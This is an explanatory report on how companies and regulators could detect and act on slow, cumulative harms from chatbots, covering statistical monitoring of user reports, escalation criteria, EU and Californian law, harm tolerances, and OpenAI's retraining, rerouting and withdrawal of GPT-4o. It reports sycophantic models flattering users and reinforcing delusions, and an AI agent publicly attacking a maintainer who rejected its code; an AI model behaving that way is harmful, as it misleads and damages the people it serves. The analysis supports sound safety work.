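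Suppose the true share of reports from idle sessions is 40%. After ten reports, four of them from idle sessions, the gambler has £2.75. At that rate, the total passes £100 after about 46 reports. The real method would take longer, because it starts with no bet and has to learn how much to stake.

Somebody playing a fair game with £1 has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching £100, however long they play. If the chance were higher, they could stop on reaching £100 and come out ahead on average, which is impossible in a fair game. This result is called Ville's inequality. Because the limit holds for the whole game, the administrator can check for a pattern after every report without raising the risk of a false alarm above 1%. With ten groups at 1% each, the risk of any false alarm is at most 10%.

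The number of reports needed grows slowly as groups are added, because the threshold depends on the logarithm of the number of groups. In the example, testing 1,000 groups instead of ten would raise the number of reports needed from about 46 to about 91. This partly solves the problem with charts of separate sessions, where the operator has to guess in advance which ones matter. An operator who attaches basic facts to each report, such as model version, conversation length and time since the last message, could test hundreds of guesses at once.

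Small groups take more reports to find. If idle sessions were 1% of the total and accounted for 4% of the reports, the excess would still be fourfold, but the gambler would need about 580 reports. The method can also be slow to detect a fault that appears late, because the bet changes less as ordinary reports accumulate. Restarting the score when a new model comes out would help with this.

### Vaccines and mortgages

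Dai, Gradu and colleagues tried the method on real VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle that some people, mostly young men, developed after COVID-19 vaccination. They took the reports in order of arrival and divided vaccinated people into 29 groups by age and sex. With β = 2 and a 10% risk of a false alarm, the method flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. With the stricter β = 3, it flagged them after 80 reports, on 5 April. Only later studies, which used more data, established the pattern in young men.

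This is a good result, but the researchers had the advantage of hindsight and knew to look at myocarditis. Somebody working at the time would have needed a reason to pick it, though doctors were already publishing case reports in early 2021. The researchers also had to estimate how many young men had been vaccinated, which they did by multiplying the share of vaccinated people who were young by the share who were men.

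Their second test concerned discrimination in US mortgage lending, where no reports existed. They took 183,000 applicants whom three large lenders had turned down in 2019 and simulated which of them would complain. They counted a refusal as harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio. Some simulated complaints came from people with poor finances whom a lender might reasonably refuse, so the method had to handle reports that did not reflect the harm. The test covered 115 groups defined by race, sex and age.

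The table gives the average number of reports before the first alarm. The number in brackets is the flagged group's true rate of harm divided by the average rate.

| Excess tested (β) | Applicants in good financial health complain most | Everyone refused complains | Applicants in poor financial health complain most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 (1.70) | 519 (1.65) | 403 (1.65) |
| 1.4 | 1,542 (1.77) | 1,073 (1.72) | 718 (1.68) |
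| 1.6 | 4,157 (1.82) | 2,714 (1.75) | 1,688 (1.71) |
| 1.8 | 16,425 (1.98) | 9,977 (1.89) | 4,629 (1.76) |

The flagged groups had suffered substantially more harm than average even when the wrong people complained most. But a modest increase in β delayed the alarm much longer, and in one of the 100 runs behind the 16,425 figure, the test had still not raised it after 40,000 reports. The researchers suggest starting with a low β and raising it later, which does not invalidate the result. A quicker but less rigorous test was riskier. With β = 1.6 and complaints mostly from people in poor financial health, it raised the alarm after 271 reports, but the groups it flagged had on average only 1.05 times the usual rate of harm.

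Neither trial involved a chatbot. The method only finds groups that suffer more than others, which is a serious limitation for chatbots. If a model becomes more sycophantic with everybody, each group's share of the reports stays about the same and no score rises. To find a fault like that, the administrator has to compare current reports with earlier ones.

### Doctors' comments on an AI scribe

In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) pooled doctors' comments on software that listens to medical appointments and drafts the notes. Doctors in a large US hospital system used the software in their ordinary work and could comment on each note inside the app. The researchers used a computer to group similar comments and removed those that had nothing to do with safety.

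The largest remaining group, 18.5% of the safety comments, concerned medication errors, such as a misspelled drug name or a wrong dose. The software also recorded conditions that patients did not have. Each error would look like an isolated slip to the doctor who corrected it.

Voluntary reporting is also uneven. The 470 doctors used the software in 50,123 appointments and commented on 467 of them, less than 1%. All the comments came from 55 doctors, and one doctor wrote 151. A separate group of complaints about sleep medicine, 17.2% of the total, seems to come mostly from a single specialist. The software may be poor at sleep medicine, or one sleep doctor may be unusually conscientious about reporting. Counting each reporter only once would stop one person from creating a pattern, but it would also discard useful detail.

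The other 415 doctors left no comments, but this doesn't show that their notes were accurate. Dai, Huang and colleagues point out that a doctor can correct a mistake without reporting it. They treat the comments as signs that problems exist and draw no conclusion about how common those problems are.

### X and Reddit as informal reporting systems

Social media served as a reporting system when OpenAI released its sycophantic update in April 2025. Users posted examples on X, likes and reposts pushed the most striking ones to the top, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Dai, Raji and colleagues suggest that X's timeline worked as a crude way of pooling reports, because it showed that many people had the same complaint.

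Faults spread this way when they make good posts. Praise for an absurd business idea is funny and fits in a screenshot. Around the same time, people on Reddit were describing relatives who had developed spiritual delusions over weeks of talking to ChatGPT. Magazines and newspapers picked up the stories, but no comparably quick response followed. Dai, Raji and colleagues speculate that this was partly because long personal accounts in separate threads look like individual tragedies rather than evidence about a product. They also give the more obvious reason that OpenAI could roll back an update but had no such remedy for delusions.

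Someone reading Reddit systematically could have found a pattern much earlier. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts written between December 2022 and November 2025 on the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT. They used a sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network, to sort the posts by recurring features rather than by topics chosen in advance. A language model then labelled each post.

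Posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% of the total in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. These were largely different people, since only 364 posts fell into both categories, out of more than 2,000 in each. Both trends turned upwards at the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, but the method only allowed a trend to change direction on the dates of twelve major releases. The researchers make no causal claim, and other changes, such as ChatGPT's memory feature, arrived at about the same time.

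They also asked when a person watching at the time would have noticed. Their monitoring method, PuLSE, uses the same kind of continuous test but compares a topic's current share of posts with its own past share, so it can detect a change that affects everyone. It would have raised an alert about therapy posts on 29 October 2024, six months before the rollback.

That date depends on choices made in hindsight. The researchers chose to track therapy knowing that it had become important. An alert about users expressing gratitude to ChatGPT would have come at about the same time, and it is hard to say whether anybody would have thought it worth investigating. The description of "therapy" that the software had learned from posts up to March 2023 never produced an alert, because people later wrote about the subject differently. The software needed a description relearned in April 2024 to produce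 one.

Posts also show what people find worth writing about, which is different from what they do. OpenAI's economists estimated that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues. Reddit's users are younger, more male and better educated than the general population. More talk of therapy does not necessarily mean more harm, since a fifth of the posts about therapy alone described how ChatGPT had helped.

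OpenAI also probably would not have learned anything new from an alert in October 2024. The company had written in August 2024, in the document that accompanied GPT-4o, that users might come to rely on the model emotionally. Altman said a year later that it had been tracking the issue closely for "the past year or so". An outside alert might still have helped journalists, doctors and regulators, who had only anecdotes at the time. But a company that already knows about a problem needs a commitment to act at a certain point more than another signal.

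### People who do not report

Pooling reports works best when people know that a chatbot has harmed them, but users of a flattering chatbot often mistake its answers for fair advice. Delusions are even harder to detect this way, because the person believes the chatbot is right.

Relatives and friends can fill part of this gap, as they did in the accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed. Dai, Raji and colleagues list families among those who might be allowed to report on a chatbot. A report button inside the app would not reach families, and it would also miss people who live alone and have stopped talking to others, who may be at greatest risk.

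Comparing shares can miss the worst-affected group if that group under-reports. Suppose the heaviest users are 5% of the total and suffer harm at four times the average rate, but send only a quarter of the average number of reports per harmed person. They then send 5% of the reports, which matches their share of users, so collecting more reports will not flag them. The formula's assumption about b limits over-reporting, so it protects against false accusations but does not correct for under-reporting. An administrator would need another source, such as a survey of a random sample of users, to find out who is not reporting.

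Outsiders have a further problem, since the comparison requires each group's share of users. A government survey supplied this for vaccines, but usually only the company knows how many people use its chatbot for three hours a day. Mozilla got around this in 2020 and 2021 with RegretsReporter, a browser extension that volunteers used to report YouTube videos they regretted watching. Mozilla found that YouTube's own recommendations were responsible for a disproportionate share of these videos, and that people in non-English-speaking countries fared worst. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm as a result.

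Reports can also mislead when people complain loudly about an improvement. In the week after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, 1,332 posts on the ChatGPT forum, 27% of the total, were complaints about the new version, the loss of the old one or missing conversations. Dai, Garcia and colleagues found that at least 30% of these involved emotional attachment or support. An administrator who only counted complaints would have recommended bringing back the more sycophantic model. Some of the people complaining were in real distress, a harm that OpenAI had not expected on that scale, and an administrator would have had to weigh it against the harm the old model was doing to people who had not complained.

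## Deciding when an ongoing harm requires action

Charts, trials and pooled reports can show that a harm exists or is getting worse, but someone has to decide when it is bad enough to act on. That decision is harder to postpone if a limit already exists. Organisations put such limits in their escalation criteria.

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, give the full account of the stress test that produced the term "standing condition". They wanted to know when an AI incident in one country should involve others. The threshold for that is higher than for a company to fix its own product, but ongoing harms complicate both decisions in the same way.

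### Eight criteria and ten incidents

The team began with 27 candidate criteria from AI laws, incident databases and the rules of other industries, and kept eight. Assessors work through them in order:

1. Was an AI system part of the cause? If not, they discard the case. If the evidence is weak, they keep the case open and look for more.
2. Does an exclusion apply, such as one for military systems? The written criteria contain none.
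3. Has an AI system given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, has somebody stolen the weights of a dangerous model, or has a developer lost the ability to shut a system down? Any of these means escalation at once, even if nobody has come to harm.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, assessors add up the harm and judge the group as one case.
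5. Has the harm in any one category, such as physical injury or loss of privacy, reached level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) on a five-point scale? If so, they escalate.
6. Has harm occurred in at least two countries, or is it spreading across a border in a way that needs action abroad or does permanent damage? If so, they escalate.
7. Does permanent damage in one country have consequences for others? If so, they escalate.
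8. Did somebody narrowly avert a severe incident that could happen to other developers or countries? If so, they send an alert.

The immediate triggers follow a precedent from public health. The International Health Regulations require governments to notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox.

Five of the ten incidents escalated. In the first, state-linked hackers used Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries. In the second, Russia's military intelligence agency ran a fake news campaign with generative AI. In the third, a linked network of websites planted propaganda where AI developers would collect it as training data. The other two were the sexualised images that users made with Grok and psychological harm to chatbot users.

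Two incidents led to alerts. In one, security researchers found an open database containing about 1.5 million access tokens at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. In the other, an AI agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code.

The assessors discarded the remaining three. Nobody knew whether AI had played a part in an alleged ricin plot in India. OpenAI had allegedly failed to tell the authorities about violent chats before a school shooting in Canada, but this was a missed chance to detect the attacker, and the chatbot did not cause the attack. The assessors left out the Israeli army's reported use of AI to choose targets because it was military, although their second criterion excludes nothing and the case would probably have scored the maximum for severity.

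The espionage campaign shows why discrete, severe events were easy to classify. Anthropic had detected it and could describe how the hackers used its model.

### How psychological harm got through

Assessors found the case of the chatbot users much harder. They cannot tell from a single conversation whether the person would have become ill without the chatbot, so they struggled with the first criterion until they grouped the interactions into one case.

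The combined case still failed the severity test, scoring level 3 in several categories and level 4 in none. The scale defines severe harm by tangible outcomes, so emotional dependence or a distorted sense of reality is hard to score as severe, and it has no method for adding up harm across categories. According to one passage of the paper, the Grok images also reached only level 3, but according to another, they met the severity test once the assessors had added up the harm. The scale also did not account for victims' ages, although an outside investigation had found that nearly 10% of the material it recovered showed minors in sexual activities.

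The assessors escalated psychological harm only because it had crossed borders. The evidence of this was strong for the images, since regulators in twelve jurisdictions had opened investigations. For the chatbots, most confirmed cases came from US reporting, and the assessors inferred that the harm had spread further because people use the products worldwide. That inference is reasonable, but it would hold for almost any harm from a popular chatbot, including a mild one.

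Once assessors have found an ongoing harm in a global product, the cross-border test is met every week. If they treat this as a reason to escalate, the emergency never ends, and officials cannot distinguish a bad week from an ordinary one. If they ignore it because nothing new has happened, the harm could double without anyone having to respond. Gomez and colleagues conclude that the useful trigger is an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of a harm.

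### Triggers in EU and Californian law

Current law mostly depends on events. Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act, which appears as amended in July 2026 in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), treats an AI incident or malfunction as serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
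- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

"Indirectly" is broad, and a suicide after months of conversation could well qualify. In that case the law would apply to a cumulative harm only after the person had died. The Act has no time window or minimum number of related cases that would turn many small harms into a serious incident. If the share of a chatbot's users with signs of psychosis doubled, the company would have no clear duty to report it until it learned of a particular person who had been seriously harmed. It is also unclear whether a chatbot has malfunctioned if it flatters people because of its training. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes that many terms in the definition are undefined or vague and that industry has criticised them.

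Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. This duty was due to start in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), but the July amendments postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 should therefore have little practical effect before those dates. Even afterwards, it will cover a general chatbot only if somebody puts the chatbot to a high-risk use.

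A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) notes that the guidance also covers "widespread infringements". The Act uses this term for breaches of EU law that harm the collective interests of people in several member states. This is the closest Article 73 comes to a trigger for diffuse harm, but it requires an unlawful act, which a rising rate of distress among users may not involve.

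A separate duty applies to the companies behind the most powerful general-purpose models. Under Article 55, they must track serious incidents, which have the same definition here, and report them to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A voluntary code of practice for these companies counts mental as well as physical harm to health, but it sets no limit on how common such harm may become. The duty has some practical effect, since Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported in November that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

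California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and is narrower. Developers of the largest models must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers tampering with or theft of model weights that results in death or injury, loss of control of a model that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident involving a weapon of mass destruction, serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control.

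Psychological harm from chatbots would almost never qualify under SB 53, even if the state added up every case, because it does not arise in any of these ways. The EU's definition does include this kind of harm, so a rule for adding cases together would do more there.

The focus on events is not peculiar to legislators. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* also treats incidents as events.

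### Adding small incidents together

EU financial law has a pooling rule. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and other financial firms to report major computer incidents. In most cases, an incident is major if it affects a critical service and passes at least two thresholds, which include more than 100,000 clients or 10% of clients affected, a duration of more than 24 hours, effects in two or more member states, and losses above €100,000.

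Smaller incidents count together as one major incident if they meet three conditions:

- they happened at least twice within six months
- they have the same apparent root cause
- together they meet the conditions for a major incident

Firms have to check for such patterns every month.

Suppose a faulty backup job stops a large bank's payments for an hour each month. Each failure affects 20,000 clients in one country and costs €18,000, so none passes any reporting threshold. If each failure affects different clients, the total after six months is 120,000 clients and €108,000, which passes two thresholds, so the bank has to report.

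Gomez and colleagues adapted this rule for AI, with a different time window for each kind of shared cause. Incidents from the same model or dataset count together if they happen within about 30 days. The window is about 60 days for incidents involving the same type of product or group of users, and about 90 days when different models show the same behaviour, such as sycophancy.

Suppose three people are hospitalized in the same 90-day period after chatbots from three different companies encouraged their delusions. Each company knows of at most one case. Only a body that received reports from all three companies could connect the cases, and no body currently receives them.

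The rule also needs a date for each incident, which is a problem for harm that took a year to develop. Assessors could use the date of a hospital admission or a report, but then the window would be based on when people sought help. The window can also close too early. Investigators linked the incidents in the Russian campaign months or years after they happened, and the proposed criteria contain no way to reopen a window.

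Finding a shared cause is also harder, because a person's breakdown usually has several causes, while engineers can trace six outages to one backup job. DORA requires only an "apparent" root cause, and the health regulations cover events "caused by or associated with" a disease. An AI rule would need similarly loose wording, supported by evidence that a certain kind of interaction leads to harm more often than usual.

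Even with good data, pooling solves only part of the problem. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will accumulate enough cases to pass a fixed total every six months, however carefully the company runs it. The rule would get the harm recognised the first time, but would then trigger in every later period.

### Setting a tolerance

Card fraud also costs some customers money every day, and no bank treats each day as a new emergency. Fraud teams monitor losses against a baseline and escalate when the losses leave an agreed range. They may look at the total over a period, how fast it is rising, or how far it is from the expected figure.

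The Bank of England applies a related idea to interruptions of service. Financial firms must set an impact tolerance, the point at which a disruption becomes intolerable, for each important service. For payments, this might be a maximum number of hours without service. The idea suits gradual harm less well than fraud monitoring does, because a firm can count the hours only from a clear start. Its main lesson is that firms must choose the limit before anything goes wrong.

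To apply tolerances to AI, Gomez and colleagues propose that developers first agree on categories of harm, since OpenAI and Anthropic currently measure different things. Developers would then have to measure harm continuously rather than publish occasional studies. Only after that could anyone set tolerances, such as limits on a sudden spike, a sustained rise, or harm in a particular group.

An invented example shows how this could work. A chatbot has 10 million weekly users. In a normal week, 70 in every 100,000 show possible signs of psychosis or mania, or 7,000 people in all. The company and its regulator agree on three limits:

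- If the rate exceeds 90 in any one week, the company checks its recent releases immediately and rolls back any that look suspicious.
- If the four-week average exceeds 77, which is 10% above the baseline, the company investigates and reports within 30 days.
- If the four-week average exceeds 85, it notifies the regulator and restricts the likeliest causes, such as very long conversations, even if it has not yet proved what is wrong.

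The rates in the first three weeks are 70, 71 and 69. Then they start to rise.

| Week | Users with signs, per 100,000 | Four-week average | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 72 | 70.5 | None |
| 5 | 75 | 71.8 | None |
| 6 | 77 | 73.3 | None |
| 7 | 80 | 76.0 | None |
| 8 | 83 | 78.8 | Investigation |
| 9 | 86 | 81.5 | Investigation continues |
| 10 | 88 | 84.3 | Investigation continues |
| 11 | 89 | 86.5 | Restrictions and notice to regulator |

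The rate never rises by more than three points in a week and never reaches the one-week limit, but by week 11 about 1,900 more people a week show signs than at the baseline. A rule that triggered whenever any user showed signs would have been active from the start, and one that required a single severe event might never have triggered.

The limits catch different failures. If a bad update had raised the rate from 69 to 95 in week 4, the one-week limit would have triggered immediately, but the four-week average would have been only 76.3.

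A limit on the overall rate can miss a large increase in a small group. Suppose the rate is 70 for all users, then doubles to 140 among children, who are 5% of users. The overall rate rises only to 73.5, which triggers no limit. Children therefore need their own limit, and some companies could apply one because they already estimate users' ages. Gomez and colleagues similarly propose that severity scales give more weight to harm to vulnerable people.

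The total number of people affected matters too. If the number of users doubles and the rate stays at 70, another 7,000 people a week show signs, but a limit based only on the rate would not account for the increase. Small services would need a looser limit, because with 100,000 users, chance alone would push the four-week average above 77 about one time in twenty.

Crossing a limit does not prove that the chatbot is causing the harm. More people who are already ill may have started using it, or the classifier may have changed, so the lower limit in the example leads only to an investigation. The upper limit requires action without proof, so the company will sometimes restrict a harmless feature. That is reasonable if the alternative is to spend months looking for a cause while the rate keeps rising.

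### Who chooses the limit

An obvious objection is that companies would choose lenient baselines. If the company in the example had set its baseline during a bad period, when the rate was 85, the same percentage margins would have triggered nothing in any of the eleven weeks. Gomez and colleagues argue that developers already set their own baselines by default, and that the published rates for ChatGPT and Claude imply that the companies consider them acceptable. The second claim is slightly overstated, since OpenAI published its estimates while announcing changes meant to improve ChatGPT's responses. However, no one outside the companies has agreed to the rates.

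A regulator could approve each baseline, but it would have little evidence for the decision. Gomez and Machado's summary of the project, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, leaves open which baselines are acceptable and how large a change should trigger escalation.

Even an honest baseline can make a high level of harm seem normal. A rule that only compares harm with the baseline would accept 7,000 people a week with signs of psychosis as the starting point and never require the company to reduce that number. Banks have a reason to reduce fraud because they often have to refund customers. Apart from lawsuits and bad publicity, a chatbot company loses much less when a user becomes ill, so the comparison with fraud is weakest here. A tolerance for psychological harm would need something to replace the bank's incentive, such as a limit that falls every year or an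 absolute ceiling that the company has to justify.

Lawmakers may decide that some harms are unacceptable at any level. The EU responded to sexualised deepfakes by banning AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban starts in December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explain that it also covers general systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack adequate safeguards. Safeguards can be adequate if they "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material, so regulators may still have to judge how many failures are too many. A ban on sycophancy would be much harder to write, because agreeing with a user is often the right answer.

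Another difficulty is that the companies hold the data. A developer can see a worrying conversation but not the hospital admission that follows, and the hospital can't see the conversation. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry" and consider it an argument for mandatory reporting, because the developer has the least incentive to come forward. They also suggest that companies share totals and trends through an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum, without revealing individual conversations.

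Mandatory reporting would not be enough if the company also controlled the measurement. A tolerance gives the company a reason to prefer a less sensitive classifier, which would lower the reported rate without reducing the harm. An outside auditor would need to test the classifier regularly on conversations that clinicians have labelled.

The finding that the criteria work well for discrete events is tentative, because it is based on only ten incidents and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have reached different results. The problem with standing conditions is better supported. Only one or two of the cases illustrate it, but it follows from the wording of the cross-border test. The proposed solution has the least evidence. Financial firms have used pooling and tolerances, but Gomez and colleagues found no AI framework that triggers on an abnormal change in an ongoing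 harm, and they did not test any tolerances of their own.

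## Correcting harm that a rollback cannot undo

When a harm exceeds the tolerance set for it, the company has to respond. In an ordinary incident, it would contain the failure and then restore a version that worked. OpenAI did this in April 2025, but the version it restored still flattered people, as did its competitors' models. If no earlier version was safe, containment can only mean lowering the rate of harmful replies, and recovery means keeping it low.

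Harm already done to people needs a remedy other than a rollback. Someone who left a partner on a chatbot's advice, or who has believed in a conspiracy for a year, does not recover because the company changed the model. A better model only avoids adding to the harm. The company can also tell people what happened, and a court can order it to pay damages.

### Retraining

In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI reported 65% to 80% fewer responses that did not fully comply with its own written guides to sensitive conversations. Under these guides, if a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, for example, the model should acknowledge the user's fear without agreeing with the belief. If a user prefers the chatbot to real people, the model should encourage contact with real people. More than 170 clinicians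 helped, some by writing ideal answers and some by rating responses.

OpenAI measured the change in three ways:

| Type of conversation | Fall in poor responses in real use, from the August version of GPT-5 (OpenAI's estimate) | Fall in poor responses in difficult conversations, from GPT-4o (clinicians' ratings) | Good responses on a difficult test, August and October versions (automated grader) |
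|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% (677 responses) | 27% and 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% (630 responses) | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% (507 responses) | 50% and 97% |

The headline figures come from the first column, where OpenAI's own systems judged real conversations against OpenAI's standard. The fall in the suicide category also reflects other safeguards the company introduced at the time. The clinicians' ratings are the most persuasive evidence because clinicians have relevant training. The clinicians found a smaller improvement, although they used a different comparison and harder conversations. On those conversations, the new model still gave about half to three-fifths as many poor answers as GPT-4o.

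OpenAI did not report how often the model originally responded poorly in real use, so outsiders cannot work out how many poor responses remain. A 65% fall leaves 3.5% if the model used to answer 10% of these messages poorly, and 14% if it used to answer 40% poorly. All three measurements also cover only what the model wrote, so they don't show whether users were better off.

Retraining can also make one behaviour safer and another less safe. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) compared GPT-4o with two later OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. Each model went through 14 scripted ten-turn conversations five times, and a language model scored all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10. The average score for recognising a crisis rose from 8.41 for GPT-4o to 9.20 for GPT-5-mini. In a conversation with a minor about self-harm, GPT-4o scored 3.6 in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never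 scored below 7.8.

The score for avoiding unsafe advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28. In a conversation about panic attacks, it fell from 9.68 to 7.64, because the newer model was more willing to give advice that the researchers thought a professional should give. The study did not test the model that OpenAI retrained in October, and an automated judge can be wrong about what is clinically safe. Still, a company that set a tolerance only for missed crises would have seen nothing but improvement.

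### Rerouting sensitive conversations

A company can also keep a flawed model in use but send the riskiest conversations to another model. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced in September that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Reasoning models, which spend longer on an answer, followed safety guidelines more consistently in OpenAI's tests.

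Rerouting messages to another model takes effect immediately but does not fix the underlying fault. OpenAI was testing this by the end of the month. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system decided message by message whether to reroute and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

Users who didn't ask might notice only that a familiar chatbot had started to answer differently, perhaps while they were in distress. Many users who preferred GPT-4o resented this. Rerouting also depends on a sign that the system can detect. If a chatbot is slowly convincing someone that they have made a great discovery, that person may be elated, and their messages would show no sign of acute distress.

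The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that OpenAI later switched off the router for people on its free and cheapest paid plans, because feedback showed that they preferred the standard chat. The router had also been forwarding distressed users, so people on those plans lost that protection. OpenAI defended the change by saying that its newer default model, GPT-5.2 Instant, scored better on safety benchmarks. The decision may well have been reasonable, but the protection had depended on a general feature that OpenAI could drop for commercial reasons. A safeguard of this kind needs a dedicated owner and its own test for removal.

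### Carrying warning signs between conversations

A router that checks one conversation at a time misses a danger that is visible only across several. Suppose a user tells ChatGPT on Monday that they see no reason to go on, then asks in a new chat on Thursday about the risks of a common medicine. The second question looks ordinary without the context of the first conversation.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a method for such cases called safety summaries. When a conversation contains signs of serious risk, a model trained for safety reasoning writes a short factual note about them. ChatGPT uses the note if a later conversation raises a serious safety concern and the note is relevant to it. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to respond more cautiously in these cases, for example by withholding dangerous details, calming the conversation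 or suggesting other help. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to write a note, how much of the past to include and how long the note should influence replies.

OpenAI tested the method on invented high-risk situations spread over several conversations. With GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time, the safe-response score improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. Within single long conversations, the updates improved the score by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others.

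These percentages are increases in safe responses, so they are not comparable with the October figures, which were reductions in poor ones. They are also hard to interpret without the starting rate. If they are relative increases, a 39% improvement could take safe responses from 60% to 83%, which would remove more than half of the unsafe ones, or from 20% to 28%, which would remove about a tenth. The company ran all the tests itself, on cases chosen to be difficult.

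The method reduces users' privacy, because OpenAI now keeps notes about some users' suicidal thoughts or violent intentions that those users did not ask it to write. It described the notes as narrow in scope, kept only "for a limited time" and separate from ChatGPT's general memory. It did not say how long it keeps the notes or whether users can read, correct or delete them.

Some notes will also be wrong. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. A novelist who asked about suicide for a plot could find ChatGPT guarded about a harmless question days later, with no way of knowing why. OpenAI found no meaningful loss of quality in everyday chats, but that test would include hardly anyone with a mistaken note.

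Keeping the summaries longer would catch more cumulative harm but reduce privacy further. In the Raine case, the family alleges that the flagged messages increased over about four months. Summaries that expired after two weeks could not have shown a rise that slow. The summaries also cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. No comparable feature yet tracks a growing delusion or attachment to the chatbot across conversations, although both build up in much the same way.

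### Withdrawing GPT-4o

If a model does harm that retraining cannot fix well enough, the company can withdraw it. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice, and both times some users suffered from losing it.

GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed it for most users. After protests, OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of these subscribers had needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth.

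Protesters used the hashtag #Keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts on X from 6 to 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. One student had told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". The posts came from only 381 accounts, and Lai warns that people may exaggerate for a public audience, so the posts are good evidence that some users grieved but not of how many did.

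Lai also found that users who wrote about losing their choice of model were more likely to frame the protest as a matter of rights, so part of the anger was about how OpenAI had made the change.

The second withdrawal was more gradual. OpenAI first gave its newer models a warmer manner and let users adjust it. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that was probably still hundreds of thousands of people. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business customers could keep it in their custom chatbots until 3 April. Outside developers could keep using it in their own software. Users' old conversations continued on newer models.

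OpenAI's announcement that it was retiring GPT-4o did not mention safety as a reason. Small (2026), in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model*, noted that the company faced several wrongful death lawsuits that mentioned GPT-4o, and that more than 21,000 people had signed a petition to save the model. OpenAI presented the retirement as routine, and so avoided telling the remaining users that the model might have been bad for them.

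Advance notice and warmer successor models did not prevent distress. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. Posting peaked around the final retirement in February rather than the sudden removal in August, although by February the campaign was better organised and the loss was permanent. In 37% of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, users cited trust, emotional support or the relationship, and in 28% they argued that nothing else could replace it. Only about 2% of the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives.

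Users often complained that the newer models had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman tested this and found almost identical empathy scores for all three models, between 8.73 and 8.83. Their automated judge gave nearly every reply a high mark, so the scores may not reflect differences in wording and rhythm that people feel. Users may also have missed one particular companion, in which case an equally empathetic replacement would not have helped.

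Even an ordinary update can feel like a loss to users who rely emotionally on a model. In a Reddit community for people with AI companions, *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) found that 16.7% of discussions concerned coping with model updates and loss. Some members reported that their companion's personality was drifting even when the model version had not changed. Retraining a model to discourage emotional reliance could therefore hurt the people who already rely on it most.

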